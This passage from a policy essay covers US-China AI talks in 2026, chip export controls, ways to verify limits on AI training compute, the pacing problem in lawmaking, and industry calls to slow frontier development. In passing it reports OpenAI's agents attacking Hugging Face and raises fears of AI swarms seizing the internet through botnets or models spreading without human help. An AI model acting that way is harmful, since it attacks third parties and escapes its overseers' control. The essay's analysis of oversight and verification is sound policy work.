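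These findings call for some caution because states often sign treaties they would have obeyed anyway, and researchers cannot assign treaties to countries at random. An average across many human rights and environmental agreements is also a poor guide to a deal between two rivals who watch each other constantly. Still, the finding on enforcement fits both the game above and the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty with trade penalties. It is evidence against a red-lines agreement that only declares certain uses unacceptable, unless the signatories had no wish to pursue those uses.

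### The US-China talks of 2026

Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the Washington summit, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump's preferred term for the technology, with its next meeting due by November. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

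The channel is the year's firmest result because both governments announced it. The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November match less closely.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions | Xi said that AI must always remain under human control |
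| Regulation | Trump said both want moderate rules and had agreed on "joint guardrails" | The two sides promised more cooperation on AI |

Bessent described the military commitment on American television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it. In one, humans take part in any military decision that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation starts without a human, which would let machines start small attacks on their own. He did not say whether a person must approve each target or only the operation as a whole.

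China's version, from its official news agency, appears in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent said, but it is a general principle that does not mention weapons. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese statement promised greater cooperation on AI, but that the meeting produced no major breakthrough. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

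Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports the phrase from a press conference on 20 November, along with Trump's remark that he would accept reasonable rules but not ones that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. At the summit in Shenzhen he had also promised to oppose "globalist" attempts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). The two positions are consistent if he wants a bargain with Xi alone, but he has not named any rule it would contain.

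Even the military commitment would have limited effect on existential risk. It would lower the danger of a machine starting a war, which was Musk's example of loss of control, but it would not slow the development of more capable models. Bessent insisted that the commitment had nothing to do with the AI race, in which he said America must stay ahead.

### Chip controls as pressure and as an obstacle

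Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempts companies headquartered in the United States, and took effect on the day the leaders met. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The published accounts of the meeting do not mention chips.

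The United States could offer to relax its export controls on chips in return for inspections or limits on training. The controls are less useful as a threat once they are in force, because China already suffers much of the harm whether or not it cooperates. They also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they may buy with a licence, because they were building their own supply, though he thought the companies were many years behind. If China catches up, Washington will lose its leverage, and a treaty like MIRI's would have to cover a second supply chain in a country that has little reason to welcome American inspectors.

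The next chance for progress is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 (TASR, *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami*, 2026). Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026), but on 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some way. At the summit, the two governments could make the military commitment much firmer by publishing the same sentence about it.

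## How compliance with an agreement could be verified

A state that has promised to limit AI training could break its promise in a data centre it has declared, in one it has hidden, or in a laboratory that looks for ways to do more with less computing power. Inspectors would need different methods for each.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work on data centres into four checks. Suppose a company reports that 10,000 chips spent a month answering customers' questions. Inspectors must confirm that:

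1. the chips did the work the company reported;
2. the model they ran meets the agreed rules, for example by passing a test for biological weapons risks;
3. the company did not use much of the chips' time for something it left out of its report;
4. neither the company nor its government has another large cluster elsewhere.

A cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so excellent monitoring of declared chips achieves little if nobody looks for hidden ones.

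Most proposals start with chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to track. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up hardly any space. Only a few factories make advanced chips, and the large sites that house them are hard to hide.

### How large a hidden site would have to be

If a thousand chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed, they reach 10²⁴ operations in

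10²⁴ / (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time takes 100,000 chips. A more patient cheat needs fewer. The table assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100.

| Training compute | Chips needed for 29 days | Power | Chips needed for a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
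| 10²² FLOP | 10 | 14 kW | 1 | 1.4 kW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 80 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 14 MW | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 140 MW | 8,000 | 11 MW |

Less precise arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a well-run site could be less than half this size.

A 140-megawatt site needs a high-voltage connection and gives off heat that satellites can detect, while a 1.4-megawatt site would fit into an ordinary industrial building. States could therefore police a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP mostly by watching for large sites, although a slow run on 8,000 chips would be harder to spot. They would have to know where nearly all the chips are to police the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty.

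Chip records would have to be extremely accurate. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If inspectors traced 99% of 2 million chips, the missing 20,000 could still perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues want to locate existing chips as well as track new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Gomes cites a $160 million smuggling case. At about $30,000 each, that sum would buy more than 5,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a week.

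### Checking what the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which could in principle complete all four checks. They treat inspections as a supplement, because inspectors could miss a well-hidden site.

| Method | What it can detect | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | False reports of what a chip ran | Few, unless someone breaks the encryption | Existing features are probably too weak |
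| Taps on the links between chips | Traffic that does not match the reported work | Data passing between chips | Needs development, and new hardware for the strongest version |
| Power meters and other sensors | Chip time that reported work does not explain | Code and models that inspectors re-run | Needs development, but can be added to existing chips |
| Inspections | Missing chips, tampering, hidden rooms | Whatever inspectors see on site | Usable now |
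| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Answers that go beyond the agreed questions | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Potentially everything | Already in use |

Secure boot is a chip feature that allows only approved system software to run. That software could sign a record of every job, which inspectors would compare with the company's report. Another feature, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors test an encrypted model and see only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic.

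These features would give the clearest view of a chip's work, but they depend on hardware that belongs to the party being checked. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke into an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in hardware they have already sold, and replacing 4 million chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost some $120 billion. China would also have to trust chips designed in the United States, or the United States would have to trust chips designed in China.

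Equipment outside the chips avoids some of these problems. During training, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors could take one copy, repeat the next stretch of training on their own machines, and see whether the result roughly matches the next copy. They would then check whether the reported work accounts for all the chip time.

For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the owner reports a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and a chip at 40% of its top speed performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, the run explains

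5 × 10²⁴ / (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 3.5 million chip-hours.

The reported run leaves more than half the chip time unaccounted for, enough for a second run of the same size. But the owner might answer that its software was inefficient and the chips ran at only 20% of capacity, in which case the run accounts for nearly all the time. Inspectors would need to know how efficiently the job could have run, and Baker and colleagues give a range for AI chips from below 1% to around 90%. Power readings narrow the estimate but leave some error. An error of 10% at a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000, so a large declared data centre may be a better place to cheat than a secret one.

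Re-running the work requires the developer's code and model, which companies do not want to show to a foreign government. The proposed solution is a small sealed computer centre. The inspectors supply and guard the machines so that nobody can fake the results. The host controls what leaves the building, which would ideally be only a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant".

Taps on the links between chips would provide a separate check. The strongest version must capture all the traffic between chips, but the parts that carry it are often proprietary or sealed in the same package as the chip. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but capture less of the traffic.

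### Inspectors, staff and spies

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip in a declared data centre. If the owner has secretly removed 1,000 chips out of 100,000 and put dummies in their place, a random sample of 300 will include at least one dummy with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Sampling cannot find chips that the owner never declared, and spreading training across many small sites makes a search harder. To locate undeclared chips, inspectors need satellite images, or tips from suppliers or people who know about the project.

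Large AI projects have many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers send employees on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out. Rewards might also help. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

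If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them did. With a vetted team of 30, the chance would fall to 26%. These assumptions are generous, because a government planning to cheat would choose loyal people and watch them. Developers may also need fewer staff as AI systems take over more of the research.

Interviewers can catch people in contradictions. Lie detectors would not help much, because researchers have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

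Intelligence agencies can monitor compliance without the other side's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from them, but a small country has to trust what a larger one says its spies have found. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and prohibited interference with them.

### Which hardware measures work now

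Ansari sorted 20 hardware-related measures by readiness in April 2026. Some appear at more than one level because they exist in a simple version but not a secure one.

| Readiness | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls | They give a coarse picture or depend on the owner's cooperation |
| Near-term | Software checks of chip location, a register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers | Customers can split their work among providers |
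| Needs research and development | Operation counters in chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches | Nobody has shown that they can withstand a hostile state |
| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments approve it cryptographically, limits on links between chips | No prototype exists for the first, and new training methods may defeat the second |

The verification measures a treaty most needs are among the least ready. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic was 95% accurate in tests, but researchers have not systematically tested it against hardware owners who disguise their work. In theory, a cheat could also make a training run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train the language model BLOOM, appear as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP.

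Operation counters look feasible in theory. One design spreads 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they take up less than 1% of an H100. Each block stops part of the chip when its allowance runs out. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for good protection against attackers who study the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

Limits on the speed of links between chips may never work. They depend on frontier training runs needing fast connections, but start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over the ordinary internet. Those models are far behind the frontier, so the limits might still slow the largest runs.

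No chip can resist every attack by a government with a semiconductor laboratory, but Ansari argues that none needs to, because such attacks are too laborious to repeat on thousands of chips. It may be enough for tampering to leave traces that an inspector can find later. A back door built in at the factory is more dangerous, since it would affect every chip in a production run.

### Checking where a chip is

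A location check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. If the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light can make a round trip of only 3,000 kilometres in that time. Using several servers narrows down the chip's location. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

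The Chip Security Act, a pending bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced American chips with location checks. The requirement would start within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

The bill targets smuggling and would do only part of what a treaty needs. It covers exported chips, so China could not use it to check data centres in Texas. A location check also cannot show what a chip is doing or who is renting it, and a chip that does not respond may be broken, switched off or deliberately disconnected from the network. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its H20 chips, citing American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that there were any. A treaty would need a system that both sides had designed or at least examined.

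### Limits on research

Research is harder to monitor than training because much of it needs little equipment. Scher's 2026 paper cites a study which found that about half the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips to develop. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep up to twice that capacity outside a monitored site, and Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters reliably.

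Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers still need bigger machines to learn whether an idea works at scale. Inspectors could use these large runs as a second chance to detect secret research, by reviewing the code of every large run at a monitored data centre and asking where any unfamiliar method came from. A secret laboratory could then invent a better training method but could not use it on the biggest declared clusters without risking discovery. This check fails if the laboratory also has a large hidden cluster.

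Scher lists 28 measures, though he notes that five of them, such as educating researchers, are not verification in the usual sense. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to help most against secret projects. At known companies, he prefers automated checks, in which an AI system reads research code and alerts a human only when it finds something suspicious. A company might trick that system, and outsiders would have to confirm that the system had read all the code. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements, which would justify an investigation but not prove a violation.

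Scher guesses that making this research illegal would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a secret project will need computers and a copy of a capable model, but very few people who might reveal it. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but it works only on machines that inspectors know about. A government that reads researchers' files and searches their homes to enforce a treaty could also use those powers against its critics.

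Any research that continues also reduces the number of chips that a cheater needs. The MIRI draft assumes that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, in less than four years a job that now needs 1,000 chips would fit on 16, the number that the draft leaves unmonitored. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. Inspectors might have no warning of the next such invention, particularly if a secret laboratory made it.

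### Biological and nuclear precedents

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly a ban without inspections can fail. It has prohibited the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

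The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent for relying on whistleblowers. If even 1% of its staff had been willing to talk to foreigners, it could hardly have stayed secret for so long. Inspections might not have provided proof either. British and American experts who visited Soviet laboratories in 1991 saw strong signs of weapons work, but their hosts offered civilian explanations. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would expose commercial and defence secrets without reliably detecting violations. AI companies could object to inspections on the same grounds.

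Nuclear arms control has worked better because inspectors had objects to count. New START limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Every missile and bomber had a unique identification number, and each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. A sealed computer centre would similarly let inspectors check a model without seeing it. AI chips are harder to monitor because there are millions of them, and the same chip can be used to forecast the weather or to train a prohibited model.

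Limits on large training runs resemble nuclear arms control because chips can be counted. Limits on research are more like biological arms control, since a small laboratory can do forbidden work that looks like permitted work. One tool for this problem comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. The host cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

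### How much detection is enough, and how soon

The more a state could gain by cheating, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter it. Combining methods helps to reach that level. If three methods each have a 40% chance of exposing a project and work independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 78%. The methods are not fully independent, though, because a government that tightly controls its people can weaken interviews, whistleblowing and foreign spying all at once.

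Detecting violations quickly is just as important. If inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a project, they will find 72% of projects that last a year but only 10% of those that finish in a month. The IAEA aims to detect within about a month any diversion of material that is ready for use in a bomb. Inspectors under an AI agreement would need to detect violations at least that quickly, because 1,000 chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

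More sensitive checks also produce more false alarms. If inspectors monitor 500 honest data centres with a monthly false-alarm rate of 1%, they will wrongly suspect five a month on average. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, starting with a request for an explanation, followed by a closer investigation and then perhaps a temporary pause at the site. That would reduce the risk that a misread power meter leads to sanctions or an attack.

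The United States and China could probably verify a limit on the largest training runs today, using inspections, power records and intelligence. Verifying a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require tools that do not exist yet and much better records of chips. One estimate is that operation counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread, so work that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given ability would by then have fallen by a factor of 420 to 6,500, and what now takes 1,000 chips would take three at most. External sensors could be in place sooner, because owners could add them to chips they already have.

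Baker and colleagues accept that no limit on compute can hold back a given ability forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the newest models while societies prepare defences against what those models can do. Even for that purpose, the tools need far more work than they are getting. Baker and colleagues found that donors had granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one family of hardware designs, and expected to give another $2 to $10 million for this kind of technology after a 2025 announcement. The total would be at most $14.1 million, which would buy fewer than 500 H100 chips.

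## Whether rules can keep pace with the technology

Chip counters that might not be widespread until 2034 are an extreme case of the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Faster lawmaking would solve only part of the problem, because of a dilemma the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a government can change a technology's course easily, but it knows too little about the harm to choose well. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. City planners in 1910 could have limited cars fairly easily, but they had little idea what cars would do to cities. By 1960, planners knew about the smog and traffic, but the suburbs were full of people who could not get to work without driving.

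Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they can correct later. With AI, that advice sometimes favours regulating early, because Congress can repeal a reporting duty that proves pointless, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, about 63 months later. METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. If a law takes *m* months and the doubling time is *T* months, tasks become longer in the meantime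 by a factor of

2^(*m* / *T*).

| Law | From proposal to application | Growth at seven months | Growth at four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforcement against general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2026 (63 months) | 512-fold | 55,000-fold |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 to January 2027 (22 months) | 9-fold | 45-fold |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 to January 2026 (12 months) | 3-fold | 8-fold |

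The 55,000-fold figure is too high, because the faster trend began only around 2024. A doubling time of seven months until the end of 2023 and four months after that gives about 5,000-fold. Lawmaking also took less than two-thirds of the 63 months. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and legislators then gave companies and officials two years to prepare for enforcement.

The 5,000-fold increase in task length does not show that the danger has grown as much, because METR's tasks are mostly software work that a program can score, and METR regards its own measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. A law does not have to change as fast as the technology, but it fails when something changes that its drafters did not provide for. The AI Act has a mixed record on that test. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and the slow negotiations, which ended a year after ChatGPT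 appeared, gave legislators time to correct this serious omission. But they also excluded research models, at a time when no laboratory was running a thousand agents in an internal test, and that exclusion is one reason lawyers now dispute whether the Act covers the incidents of 2026.

Other parts of the Act will take even longer. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems. The start date for uses such as hiring and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The bodies that write the technical standards had fallen behind, and companies would have had to comply before the standards were ready. The delay does not affect the duties for frontier models. The amendment took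 only about eight months from proposal to entry into force, so the EU can legislate quickly when most governments and companies want the same thing.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Delay would matter less if governments could always catch up later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that they may not be able to. He works at MIRI and has in mind the kind of restraint that its draft treaty describes, with a limit on training compute and most chips in monitored data centres. His argument, published in August 2026, has five premises:

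1. Governments may one day decide that frontier AI is too dangerous to develop further.
2. They would have to stop dangerous models before anyone trained them, because containing them afterwards is much harder.
3. They can stop the training only while they can find the chips, while dangerous models need a lot of compute, and while enough states cooperate.
4. Current trends are eroding these conditions, in some cases irreversibly.
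5. Nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should act before they are certain.

Even a sceptic can accept the first premise, because it is qualified by "may". Keeping an option open has some value for a government that might use it well. But Barnett notes that steering or slowing AI requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it. Someone who fears state power more than AI would see that as a reason not to build the infrastructure.

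To support the second premise, he points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running the finished model takes a few. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and a state that deleted all of them could not prove to its rivals that it had done so. This argument is convincing for a model that could do great harm as a single copy, but a model that is dangerous only when thousands of copies work together would still need a large cluster, which inspectors have a better chance of finding.

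Barnett divides the ways of losing control over development into 15 pathways and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Developers defeating the monitoring of chips |
| Training limits | More efficient methods; new kinds of AI and longer computation at the time of use | Training spread over many sites; failure of limits on research | |
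| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can survive without human help | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI; a conflict or more countries at the frontier | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

His evidence on hardware is mixed. Most computing power is still in large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, smuggled chips leave no sales records, and a government that expects a ban could stockpile chips. He considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Because old chips wear out, a register started now would cover a growing share of the total, although better methods would make each chip missing from it more useful.

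Efficiency is the strongest evidence for the fourth premise. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. He expects compute limits to become unworkable if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. A card that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second manages about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If a dangerous model took 10²⁶ FLOP today, the requirement would have to fall by a factor of about 32,000, which would take

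log 32,000 / log 3 ≈ 9.4 years

at the slowest rate and only 2.5 years at the fastest. An estimate this uncertain is a poor basis for a deadline. The calculation also assumes that methods developed on large clusters work just as well on one card, which Gundlach and colleagues' findings give reason to doubt.

The third group depends on Barnett's definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model, which includes any model that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. He assumes that no existing system qualifies. But in November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If that counts as substantial help, some of the time governments had to act may already have passed. Otherwise, they need a way to tell how much help is too much,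 and Barnett concedes that nobody has one. For models that could spread without human help, he cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, and doubts that even these would be enough.

The evidence that the window is closing is weakest in politics. Barnett himself rates three of the five political pathways as reversible, and he notes that lost jobs or AI-assisted crime could turn voters against the industry. In 2026, politics mostly moved towards restraint. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes growing calls for restrictions as power shifts in Washington.

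The fifth premise could justify precautions against almost any feared technology, so it matters a great deal how burdensome the precautions are. Barnett proposes location checks in new chips, mandatory reports on capabilities and incidents, research on monitoring, and talks with China. Most of these would impose a fairly small burden and be easy to undo. He also suggests that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power instead. This would be more burdensome and harder to undo, because universities and start-ups would come to depend on a few cloud companies, which would resist any later attempt to change the rule.

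### Reasons not to hurry

Narayanan and Kapoor's point that society adopts technology slowly has good historical support. Electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first public power stations opened, and did not pass half until around 1920. If hospitals and armies adopt AI about as slowly, legislators will have years to see what goes wrong. But that delay does not protect against accidents inside AI companies, which adopt AI very quickly. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

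General duties can also last much longer than technical ones. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and inspectors can apply those words to a warehouse robot that nobody had imagined in 1974. A compute threshold, by contrast, can be out of date within a few years. But companies do not know exactly what a general duty requires until a regulator or a court decides, which is why European companies needed the Code of Practice.

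Rules written early can entrench mistakes. In 1865 the British Parliament, with steam engines in mind, required someone to walk in front of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. It did not exempt light vehicles until 1896, by which time French and German firms were building cars. Lawfare similarly argues that current state and federal bills treat AI as a static, uniform technology and that their definitions may not fit future models.

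Governments can act fast after a shock. In March 1933 Congress received an emergency banking bill, passed it and sent it to the president in a single day. Haste can do harm, though. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk without authority. A shock also has to be large enough. Members of Congress introduced two bills within days of learning that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, but neither had passed by early December. If an attack by 700 agents does not produce a law in four months, it may take a much worse event to do so, and an existential catastrophe may come without another warning.

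### Making rules adapt

Legislators can write laws that are easier to update, or prepare measures before anyone needs them.

| Remedy | Why it is faster | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Updatable standards | Legislators set the aim, and an agency or standards body revises the details | The drafting falls behind, or companies dominate it |
| Review and expiry clauses | Legislators must return to the law by a fixed date | A deadlocked legislature lets a useful law lapse |
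| Duties triggered by a capability | The duty starts as soon as a model passes a test | Nobody wrote a test for the danger that appears |
| Private regulators licensed by the state | Specialist firms can change their rules without a new law | They compete by being lenient |
| Standing emergency powers | An official can act within days | The official learns of the danger too late, or abuses the power |
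| AI used by regulators | Software can read reports and test models in hours | It shares the blind spots of the models it checks |

If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in the year an agency spends revising a rule, but only by about a fifth in the 30 days that a duty already written into law might take to start. Preparing duties in advance therefore saves far more time than drafting rules faster, provided that legislators foresaw the right danger.

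The EU's postponement shows how updatable standards can fail. Legislators left the details to expert committees so that the law would not go out of date, but the committees were late. Expiry clauses are risky because they let a law lapse through inaction. The American ban on assault weapons ended in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it. A law meant to prevent a catastrophe would be easiest to abandon after a decade without a catastrophe, even if the law was what had prevented it. A compulsory review that leaves the law in force can provide most of the benefit of an expiry clause.

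OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The company favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models score lower. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) that came next. For probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4.

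Perplexity changes smoothly, so a regulator could see a threshold approaching, and it reaches a ceiling more slowly than exam scores do. But scores are comparable only if every developer uses the same text and counts tokens the same way, and a developer could improve its score by training on that text. A model can also become much better at long tasks through reinforcement learning or better tools without predicting ordinary text any better. Like training compute, perplexity does not measure how many agents work together or how persistent they are.

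Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a market for private regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The state would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license firms to meet them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these firms. That could work for self-driving cars, where officials can count the crashes. It suits existential risk badly because an existential catastrophe has never happened, so officials could not tell whether a private regulator was preventing one or had just been lucky.

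Regulators could use AI to search incident reports or review code, which would help agencies that cannot match the industry's salaries. But the companies they regulate own the best models, so a regulator might have to use a developer's older model to check its unreleased one.

### The July letter and Amodei's plan

Some people in the industry would rather slow the technology than speed up the rules. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 by early August, including Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

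In an open letter, employees of major AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (6abc, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Despite that headline, they were asking for the means to slow down if it became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

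By September Amodei thought that point had come. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argues that current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

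His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access similar to that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

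An Anthropic co-founder supports voluntary action partly because laws take time while AI advances very quickly. He says companies should set standards in parallel with legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

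Altman agreed with Amodei. Musk said "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities, like licensing releases, would not address accidents during development. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

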